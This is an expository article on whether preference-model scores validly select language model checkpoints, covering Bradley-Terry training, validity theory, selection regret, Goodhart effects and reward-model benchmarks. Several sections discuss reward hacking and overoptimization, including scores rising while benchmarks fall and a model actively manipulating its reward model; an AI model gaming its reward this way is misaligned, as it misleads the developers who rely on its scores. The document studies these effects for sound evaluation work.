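# The validity of preference-model scores for selecting language model checkpoints

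## What a preference-model score is and how it comes to choose a checkpoint

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, and they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A run may produce ten or thirty checkpoints, but usually only one goes on to further training or to users, so somebody has to choose it. The choice can affect the model's accuracy. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Within a run, the best checkpoint typically beat the worst by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

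One way to choose a language model checkpoint is to have every checkpoint answer the same prompts, score the answers with a preference model, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average. A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another language model, chose the better of two responses. It is a type of reward model, which is any model whose output is meant to measure how good a response is, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The method is fairly cheap and works on prompts that have no answer key. It is valid if a high average means that the answers have the quality the developers want, such as sound reasoning, and not only that they resemble answers people tend to choose.

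### Training on comparisons

Preference models are trained on people's choices between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, with no numerical score for either. Ranking several responses at once produces such records faster. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

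Developers usually build the network from a language model. They replace the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a layer that has one output. They then run the prompt and the response through the network and take the output at the last token as the score.

A score on its own can't be right or wrong about a choice between two answers, so training needs a rule that turns scores into predictions. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength $p$, and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Write each strength as $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score, divide top and bottom by $e^{s_A}$, and the rule becomes

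$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$, which is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. This is logistic regression on score differences. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert presents the rule as a useful approximation that worked early on and remained in use.

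### What the scale means

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, and the data contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts. A single score therefore means very little on its own. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe how a very good answer to one request might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. This gives the scale a reference point, but they used the same shift for all prompts, so each prompt's own unknown constant remained.

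For comparing checkpoints this matters less than one might fear. Write the score of checkpoint A's response to prompt $i$ as $q_i^A + c_i$, where $c_i$ is the unknown constant for that prompt, and do the same for checkpoint B. Over $n$ prompts the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(q_i^A + c_i) - (q_i^B + c_i)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^A - q_i^B\right)$$

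and every $c_i$ drops out. This works only if both checkpoints answer the same prompts the same number of times. If A answers one set of 500 prompts and B another, or if a developer discards the prompts on which B's answer ran over the length limit and keeps them for A, some constants stay in the difference and may be larger than the effect of interest.

Average score and expected win rate can favour different checkpoints, depending on how the score gaps are spread across prompts. Suppose A scores 0.3 higher than B on nine prompts and 4 lower on the tenth. B's average is higher by 0.13. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, A has a 57% chance of winning on each of the nine prompts and a 2% chance on the tenth, which gives A an expected win rate of 52%.

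A developer could defend giving the tenth prompt that much weight if a gap of 4 really means that 98 people in 100 would choose B's answer. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested this reading of the gaps by grouping pairs of responses by score gap and counting how often people had chosen the higher-scored response. For a preference model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the counts closely matched the formula. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people agreed with the score slightly more often than the gaps implied.

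That is decent evidence for the scale as a whole, on responses like those in the training data. It doesn't show that a gap of 4 means the same on a request for a poem as on an algebra problem. Kutalev and Markoff argue that a gap of 1,000 on one request may reflect no stronger a preference than a gap of 1 on another. The loss helps explain this, because with a single recorded choice per pair it keeps falling as the gap widens. The label therefore doesn't limit the gap for a pair that the network separates easily.

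Even a perfectly calibrated score gap measures how reliably people would choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. Two answers that differ by one glaring typo could have very different scores, since nearly everyone would choose the clean one. A correct proof and one with a subtle error could have similar scores if half the annotators miss the error. Anthropic's preference model assigned high confidence to the worse answer in three test pairs of roughly this sort. In each pair, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the higher-scored one was thorough, sophisticated in tone and misleading.

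### From scores to a chosen checkpoint

The selection itself is simple.

1. Save checkpoints during the run. Chang and colleagues saved one every 25 steps and one at the end, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run.
2. Set aside prompts that play no part in training, and use the same list for every checkpoint.
3. Generate a response to every prompt from every checkpoint, with the same sampling settings and length limit.
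4. Score each response with the preference model.
5. Average the scores for each checkpoint and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

Comparing 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts requires generating and scoring 10,000 responses. Generation is normally slower than scoring, because a language model produces a response one token at a time, while the preference model processes the finished text in a single pass.

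Developers can choose by other criteria, and these differ a good deal in cost.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | How improbable the checkpoint makes held-out reference answers, token by token | Reference answers and one pass over each; no generation |
| Benchmark accuracy | The share of tasks solved | Generation, plus an answer key or test programs, which many tasks lack |
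| Preference-model score | Predicted human choice | Generation and one scoring pass per response, plus the comparisons that train the preference model |
| Language model as judge | Another model's verdict on a response or a pair | Generation, plus a run of the judge for every verdict |
| Human raters | People's choices or ratings | Generation, plus paid reading time for every response |

The developer can also keep the last checkpoint, which costs nothing and which Chang and colleagues use as their reference point. Running a judge takes enough compute to affect design. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a large model to review training samples occasionally but a smaller one to judge every response, to keep training fast. Human raters cost more still. At two minutes a response, they would need over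 330 hours to read 10,000 responses, and as long again for the next run. A preference model is attractive because the developer pays for human comparisons up front and can then use them to score any number of checkpoints, as long as the comparisons stay relevant to what the checkpoints write.

### InstructGPT's choice of SFT model

InstructGPT is an early and unusually well-described case. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by labellers, trained a preference model (their "reward model") on labellers' rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score of the model's responses. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the example answers. The models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, so the usual rule of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected one from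 about that point. But both the reward-model score and human labellers' ratings kept improving with more epochs, and the team chose its final SFT models by reward-model score on the validation prompts. The team explains in the appendix that this score had turned out to predict human preference better than validation loss did, but gives no figure.

Validation loss and preference could diverge because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the labeller's exact wording. A model trained for many epochs may concentrate its probability on its own phrasings, which raises the loss on the labeller's text, while its answers get better.

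The candidates in this search came from several training runs. The team tried seven learning rates for each of the two smaller models and five for the largest, and also varied the number of epochs, so it was using the score to choose training settings as well as stopping points. The same appendix describes a case closer to plain checkpoint selection. As baselines for InstructGPT, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. They scored the checkpoints with their 6-billion-parameter reward model and took the highest-scoring one, which for both collections came after 896,000 training examples. On FLAN the score had levelled off after about 400,000 examples, from which the team concluded that longer training was unlikely to improve human ratings, an inference that assumes the ratings follow the score.

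Reinforcement learning for the InstructGPT models started from separate two-epoch fine-tuning runs, which the team picked for low loss rather than reward-model score. The SFT models that the team selected by reward-model score served as baselines.

In 2023, developers at Meta used reward scores to compare candidate models for Llama 2. Baldo and colleagues describe how programs that check the answer have since become the standard source of reward for mathematics and code. Preference models remain useful mainly for open-ended tasks that no program can check.

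### Three claims about the same score

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well their reward models predicted labellers' choices. On labellers whose rankings had played no part in training, the accuracy was 69.6%, close to the 72.6% of cases in which the training labellers agreed with one another. It would be natural to read this as support for choosing an SFT model by the score. But it concerns pairs of responses, and at least three claims travel under the heading of an "accurate" preference model:

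- **The score picks the better of two responses.** The measure here is pairwise accuracy, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define as the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.
- **The score ranks models.** The units are now whole models. The test is whether their average scores put them in the same order as some outside measure of quality does.
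- **The score picks the best checkpoint of one run.** Only the top of the list counts, and the candidates are close relatives. The natural measure is selection regret: the quality of the best available checkpoint minus the quality of the one chosen.

A preference model's pairwise accuracy is specific to the set of pairs on which it is measured. Kutalev and Markoff trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others, then tested it on pairs of responses from their own language model. It agreed with their human assessors on 56% of the pairs, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

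A preference model can have high pairwise accuracy on the right pairs and still favour the worse checkpoint. Suppose that two responses to a prompt typically score 2 points apart, and that the preference model adds 0.3 points to the longer one whatever its quality. This changes the order of few pairs, so accuracy barely falls. But if the earlier of two neighbouring checkpoints is better by 0.1 points on average, and the later one writes longer answers to nearly every prompt, the later one will score about 0.2 points higher. Using more prompts won't help, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias. Conversely, a preference model that is right on only 55% of pairs could choose well between two checkpoints, given a few thousand prompts and errors that favour neither checkpoint.

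Ranking widely different models is easier than choosing among checkpoints. A score could always place a model with 1 billion parameters below one with 175 billion and still be useless for separating step 500 from step 525. There is some direct evidence that preference models are less accurate when both responses score highly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairwise accuracy fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to reach. They suggest that good responses may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contain fewer of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Late checkpoints of a successful run are likely to produce many pairs of high-scoring responses.

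Choosing a checkpoint by score is also harder when the run trains on that score, because later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in whatever raised it. That may be quality, or it may be a habit that the preference model happens to reward. Baldo and colleagues report runs in which the score kept rising while an outside benchmark fell. Held-out prompts, which would expose ordinary overfitting, don't protect against this because the score can rise on them too, as Lambert notes in a later lecture.

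## What validity requires, and what choosing the highest score does to it

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for intelligence, anxiety and "compulsive rigidity", because they couldn't observe any of these directly to check the results. In the 1950s they developed a vocabulary for describing what a test measures, and researchers now apply it to language models. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score adds another difficulty, because the highest score in a set is usually an overestimate.

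### Four kinds of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe four kinds of validity. Two of them, predictive and concurrent validity, rely on a criterion, an outcome that the tester cares about and can measure separately. The tester correlates people's test scores with their results on the criterion, which is measured later for predictive validity and at about the same time for concurrent validity. A developer who compares checkpoints' scores with their accuracy on mathematics problems is studying concurrent validity. But an SFT checkpoint often goes on to reinforcement learning. The developer then needs to study predictive validity, because the outcome of interest is how good the model will be after that training, and its current accuracy may not show this.

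A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. For a preference-model score, the items are the held-out prompts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, gives an example of an inadequate sample. AIME, a mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Good results on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

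Construct validity matters when no available outcome fully defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety explanation. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition unlikely.

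Suppose preference-model scores correlate 0.5 with mathematics accuracy across some checkpoints. The scores might measure reasoning, or they might measure a confident tone and tidy layout that improved over the same stretch of training. The preference model is trained to predict people's choices, so the claim that its scores also measure reasoning needs separate evidence.

The criterion can also be poor. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter. They argue that counting the dots in a test drawing may be just as good a sign of rigidity. Human ratings of reasoning are a poor criterion when the raters read quickly and miss errors, so if a preference model disagrees with its raters, the raters may be wrong.

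A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to check it. People trusted thermometers only once the readings agreed with their sense of warmth. They later trusted thermometers over that sense because the readings revealed regularities that touch could not, such as melting points that hardly vary between samples. A preference model might likewise become more reliable than its annotators, since training on thousands of judgements may average out individual slips. Establishing this would require comparable evidence, for instance that the model predicts which proofs experts later find faulty better than the annotators' own choices do. The model is unlikely to do so where most annotators make the same mistake.

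Even published benchmarks often lack evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

### Reasoning and style, each measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a test needs both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that the test agrees with independent measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity means that its correlations with measures of different qualities are clearly lower. They require both because every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the quality being measured.

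Data on schoolchildren from 1934 illustrate the problem. Classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and their ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. But their ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates were probably mostly recording a general impression of each child, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect.

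Campbell and Fiske propose separating quality from method by measuring at least two qualities with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A small version for checkpoints could use reasoning and style. Suppose a developer has two preference models, one trained on judgements of which answer is better reasoned and one on judgements of which is better written. The developer also has an independent test of each quality, the share of problems solved for reasoning and editors' ratings of the prose for style. Each cell below gives two invented numbers, the first for a case in which the reasoning score works and the second for a case in which it doesn't.

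| | Reasoning, preference model | Style, preference model | Reasoning, independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, preference model | 0.3 / 0.8 | | |
| Reasoning, independent test | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | |
| Style, independent test | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

The correlation between the reasoning score and problems solved should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. A value of 0.7 meets this requirement, and 0.2 barely does. The correlation should also be higher than the one between the reasoning score and the editors' ratings, which measure a different quality by a different method. In the bad case it is lower, at 0.2 against 0.6. Third, it should be higher than the correlation between the two preference models, which share a method but are supposed to measure different qualities. If that correlation is 0.8, the "reasoning" model and the "style" model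 mostly score checkpoints the same way. Campbell and Fiske expected most real tests of individual differences to fail this third comparison. Their fourth requirement is that the qualities relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, but with only two qualities there is hardly a pattern to check.

The correlation of 0.1 between the two independent tests, problems solved and editors' ratings, also matters. If it were 0.8, a reasoning score that actually tracked style could agree well with both, and you couldn't tell from the table. To test the score properly, the developer needs checkpoints or models that reason well and write badly, or the reverse.

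Most developers have a single preference model that gives one overall score, but they can still compare that score's correlation with problems solved to its correlation with style or length. Which correlation counts as a fault depends on the purpose. Campbell and Fiske point out that a nuisance for one tester may be the trait another wants to measure. A developer choosing a checkpoint for readability, for example, would welcome a correlation of 0.6 with the editors' ratings.

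Methods can be more or less independent. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between two methods as evidence of validity if the methods are very different, and of reliability if they are very similar. Two preference models trained on the same comparisons are very similar methods, so their agreement shows little more than that the score is repeatable. A language model used as a judge is somewhat less similar, but it may give high scores to many of the same features.

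Using a language model as judge strongly affects benchmark results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. They then tested whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they share a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or because they share a scoring method. When they divided the benchmarks into those that use a language model as judge and those that don't, a shared scoring method strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), while a shared concept had no positive effect (−0.06). So if a preference-model score agrees with a language model judge, the agreement may come more from the scoring method than from the answers.

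Scoring against an answer key doesn't isolate reasoning either. In the same data, a reasoning benchmark's ranking of models often agreed with those of knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with those of other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that general ability may explain much of this agreement, but they didn't remove its influence. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that even benchmarks for the same skill, working out which expressions refer to the same thing, ranked models differently. A developer who wants to know whether a score tracks reasoning should therefore compare it with several tests.

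### Statistics for a choice

Correlations describe a whole set of checkpoints, but the developer keeps only one. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) studies checkpoint selection for models that control robots, and its statistics apply directly to language models. Here $s_i$ is the score of checkpoint $i$ and $y_i$ is its measured quality.

- **Spearman correlation** is the correlation between the checkpoints' ranks by score and their ranks by quality. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
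- **Hit@K** is the share of runs in which the best checkpoint is among the K with the highest scores.
- **Selection regret** is the quality that the developer loses by following the score:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i y_i - y_{\hat{\imath}}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Normalized regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, so it is 0 for choosing the best and 1 for choosing the worst.

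These measures can lead to different conclusions. On a simulated pouring task, Kim and colleagues scored the 12 checkpoints of each of ten runs. The scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the robots' success rates, yet the top-scoring checkpoint was never the best one. The best was among the top three in six runs and among the top five in nine. Such scores are useful to a developer who can test a shortlist. For a developer who will keep only the top scorer, regret is the more relevant measure because it shows how much worse that checkpoint performs than the best one.

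Regret is easy to overestimate because the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy was probably lucky as well. When a checkpoint solves 65% of 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, while Chang and colleagues typically found only 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. Some of this error cancels when every checkpoint attempts the same problems, but not all of it. One remedy is to identify the best checkpoint on half the problems and measure its lead on the other half. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

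### From many models to one run

A high correlation across many models can coexist with a low one inside a single run. Suppose that the score equals quality plus an independent error. With standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ for quality and $\sigma_E$ for error, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

In a varied collection of models with $\sigma_Q = 1$, a correlation of 0.9 requires $\sigma_E$ to be about 0.48. If quality varies only a fifth as much among the checkpoints of one run, and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to $0.2/\sqrt{0.04+0.23}$, or about 0.38. It falls because the checkpoints differ less in quality, not because the preference model has got worse. Statisticians call this range restriction.

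This result depends heavily on the assumption about the error. Checkpoints from one run share many habits, and if the preference model misjudges one of these, the mistake cancels when the developer compares the checkpoints. If the error had also shrunk to a fifth, the correlation would have stayed at 0.9. The developer would have to measure how far the correlation falls in a real run, because it can't be inferred from the correlation across models.

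Differences in model size could also make preference-model scores look more valid than they are. Researchers have used statistical methods to extract a few underlying capabilities from many models' benchmark results, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that these "capabilities" are often stand-ins for size. Likewise, if larger models both reason better and write more appealing answers, score and accuracy will correlate across models even if reasoning quality has no effect on the score. The checkpoints of one run are all the same size, so size can't produce this correlation among them.

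### The highest of ten noisy scores

With a correlation of 0.38, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score still gives better expected quality than choosing at random. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints and that quality and error both follow normal distributions. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint's score is that far above the mean on average. Its expected quality is 0.38 times that, or about 0.59 standard deviations above average, while the best checkpoint's expected quality is 1.54 standard deviations above average.

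Chang and colleagues' typical gap between the best and worst checkpoints is 3.5 percentage points. For ten normal draws, the expected gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.1 points. Choosing by score would then gain about 0.7 points over picking a checkpoint at random and fall about 1.1 points short of the best.

The winner's score also greatly exaggerates its lead. The winner is probably somewhat better than the average checkpoint, but its score almost certainly has a more favorable error than average too. On the scale of the earlier example, its score is about 0.81 above the average of the ten, of which 0.12 is quality and 0.69 is error.

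This is regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which takes its four mechanisms behind the law from Manheim and Garrabrant, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people may play better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

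*Embedded Agency* recommends Bayesian statistics as the remedy for regressional Goodhart. In the example above, this means estimating each checkpoint's lead in quality as about 15% of its lead in score. The developer then has a realistic estimate of the gain but chooses the same checkpoint, because shrinking every lead by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. To choose better, the developer needs more information, such as how quickly quality usually changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If it usually changes slowly, an isolated spike in score is probably an error.

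More prompts can help too. If all of the error comes from which prompts and responses the developer happened to sample, using four times as many prompts will halve it. The correlation then rises from 0.38 to 0.64, and the expected quality of the chosen checkpoint rises from 0.59 to 0.98 standard deviations above average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens as selection becomes stricter. They consider only cases whose score exceeds a cutoff $m$ and let $m$ rise. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected quality of these cases approaches

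$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The quality of the remaining cases keeps rising with the cutoff, even though the correlation between their scores and their quality falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. Strict selection still helps, although the score can hardly rank the cases that remain.

With $c = 0$ and the variances from the example, the fraction is the same 15%. But the result assumes that quality varies more than the error, and in the example it varies less. A negative covariance can then make the fraction negative. This happens here when the correlation between quality and error is below about −0.41, and checkpoints with higher scores are then worse on average.

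### A bias that grows with training

Training can produce such a link between quality and error. Suppose a run first improves the model and then starts to make it worse, while the model's answers steadily show more of a feature that the preference model overrates.

| Checkpoint | Quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 66 | 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 68 | 5 | 73 |
| 4 | 65 | 10 | 75 |

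The developer keeps checkpoint 4, which is 3 points worse than checkpoint 3, the best of the four. This is a normalized regret of 0.375. The chosen checkpoint is only 0.25 points better than the average of the four, and the developer could have chosen it without a preference model by keeping the last one. A shortlist of the two highest-scoring checkpoints would have included checkpoint 3. The Spearman correlation between score and quality is still +0.4, and the ordinary correlation is 0.82 because checkpoint 1 is far below the rest in both score and quality. An evaluation that reported only the ordinary correlation would make the score look trustworthy.

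Kim and colleagues note that a selection score can follow early improvement but miss a later decline, so they plot scores and success rates over training to reveal this. Cronbach and Meehl point out that scores on an intelligence test should rise with age among schoolchildren, but an item that correlates 0.95 with age would be suspect. Likewise, a score that rises at every checkpoint may be measuring how long the run has lasted.

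Checkpoint 4 wins because it has the largest bias, which more prompts can't remove. If the errors were just independent normal noise, the chosen checkpoint would be better than a random one on average, and more prompts would improve the odds of choosing a better one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how such a bias can arise. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Choosing answers by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as causal Goodhart, because length correlates with quality without causing it.

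Choosing from a fixed set of checkpoints can only select for bias that is already present, but training on the score can create more, because each update reinforces whatever raised the score. The falling benchmark results in Baldo and colleagues' runs may be an example. Training can have this effect without the model intending to game the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term adversarial Goodhart for a model that actively manipulates its reward model, and considers the models in its own experiments too weak for that.

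How much this matters depends on what the run optimizes. SFT doesn't specifically reward the preference model's mistakes, though length or tone may still drift. The riskiest arrangement is to use the same preference model for both training and choosing the checkpoint. Choosing with a second preference model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias, and it may well share it if both were trained on the same comparisons.

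### Errors with heavy tails

Even random errors can ruin a choice if a few of them are enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for when quality and error are independent. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection on the score raises expected quality without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, expected quality eventually returns to its average as selection gets stricter, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from one huge error and carries almost no information about quality.

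The effect can appear with only ten checkpoints. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and each score equals quality, except that one checkpoint picked at random gets a false bonus of 5. The bonus isn't heavy-tailed in the formal sense, but it is larger than nearly any gap in quality among the ten. That checkpoint therefore almost always wins, and the developer is in effect choosing at random. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.55. With normal errors, the same correlation would give the chosen checkpoint an expected quality 0.85 standard deviations above average.

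El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where quality is low. Stricter selection then drives expected quality down to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is less heavy. The dependence between error and quality can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

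Averaging scores over prompts reduces the effect of a single extreme error on checkpoint selection, but may not reduce it enough. A response that scores 1,000 points too high raises an average over 500 prompts by 2 points, which could easily change which of two neighbouring checkpoints ranks higher. Capping extreme scores prevents this, as does comparing checkpoints by the number of prompts each one wins.

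It is less clear whether real preference models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores from the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model but were ambiguous on random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal on 30,000 strings of random tokens. These results are mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice. They also studied individual responses, so we can't tell from their results how errors in checkpoint averages behave.

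### Choosing well without measuring reasoning

A developer might reply that none of this requires the score to measure reasoning. In Cronbach and Meehl's own example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a block test is still useful if it predicts something the employer does care about. Likewise, if keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint reliably gives low regret on mathematics, it hardly matters whether the score responds to sound arguments or tidy layout.

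For selection alone, the developer needs criterion validity. The evidence for it is low regret on earlier runs, measured against a criterion the developer trusts. Those runs should resemble the new one in the kind of training, the prompts and how close the candidates are. The relationship between layout and accuracy also has to hold until the end of the run, which is more plausible in SFT than in a run that trains on the score. If regret is low, the developer can say that the rule chooses well, but not that the winning checkpoint scored highest because it reasons best.

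The reply gets weaker when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl observe that people who use tests in practice must often predict behaviour in new situations, where nobody has measured the correlation, and so have to rely on some idea of what the test measures. A developer who switches from SFT to reinforcement learning, or from school mathematics to research questions, is in that position. The score's earlier success gives some reason to expect more if the score reflected the soundness of arguments, but is a poor guide if it reflected layout.

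The reply has another problem, because measuring regret requires the criterion. A developer with a good answer key could often choose by accuracy and skip the preference model. Without a key, regret is hard to measure. Developers usually check the score on tasks that have a key and assume that it works as well on the rest. Whether it does depends on what the score measures, so they still need construct validity.

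## Whether picking the better response predicts a better model

Most published evidence about preference models comes from tests of their accuracy on responses already labelled as better or worse, and researchers publish the results as leaderboards. A developer who uses a top-ranked preference model to choose checkpoints is assuming that a model that is good at picking the better response is also good at picking the better checkpoint. Several teams have tested a related assumption by using many preference models to train a language model or filter its answers, then checking whether the preference models with the best test results gave the best outcome.

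RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first of these tests to be widely used. It has 2,985 prompts in four areas (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with a better and a worse response, such as a working program and a buggy one. The models it tests include language models that act as judges, so the broader term "reward model" fits here.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that artificially spoiled answers poorly represent the mistakes language models make on their own. Their alternative, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts.

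One part measures agreement with people. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The answers come from 20 well-known models. The other part tests whether a reward model can identify correct answers. It has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks that a program can mark, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, code and instruction following. For each prompt, the team sampled 32 responses from a single language model, so a reward model can't do well just by picking the response from the stronger of two models. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

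Frick and colleagues computed 12 metrics from these data. The main ones are:

- **Pairwise accuracy**, against human votes or against correctness.
- **Model ranking.** The reward model's choices give each of the 20 models a win rate. The metric is the Spearman or Kendall correlation between the resulting ranking and the human one.
- **Best-of-K curves.** Draw K responses to a prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and record how often it is correct as K goes from 1 to 32. If the curve rises and then falls, the larger pool is giving the reward model more chances to choose a wrong answer that it overrates. Many reward models showed this on code.
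- **Area under the ROC curve**, which is roughly the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one after the scores for each prompt have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The strongest dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the human votes and scored the correct answer higher in 69% of the correctness pairs. Averages like these can hide large differences between subjects. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct answer higher in 73% of pairs on mathematics but only 44% on code, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

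### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

To see which metrics predict how useful a reward model is, Frick and colleagues trained one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately with each of nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they labeled the highest-scoring response to each prompt "chosen" and a random other response "rejected". They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. They put the nine resulting models and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

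The nine models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. One of these four was the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and the model trained with it scored lowest.

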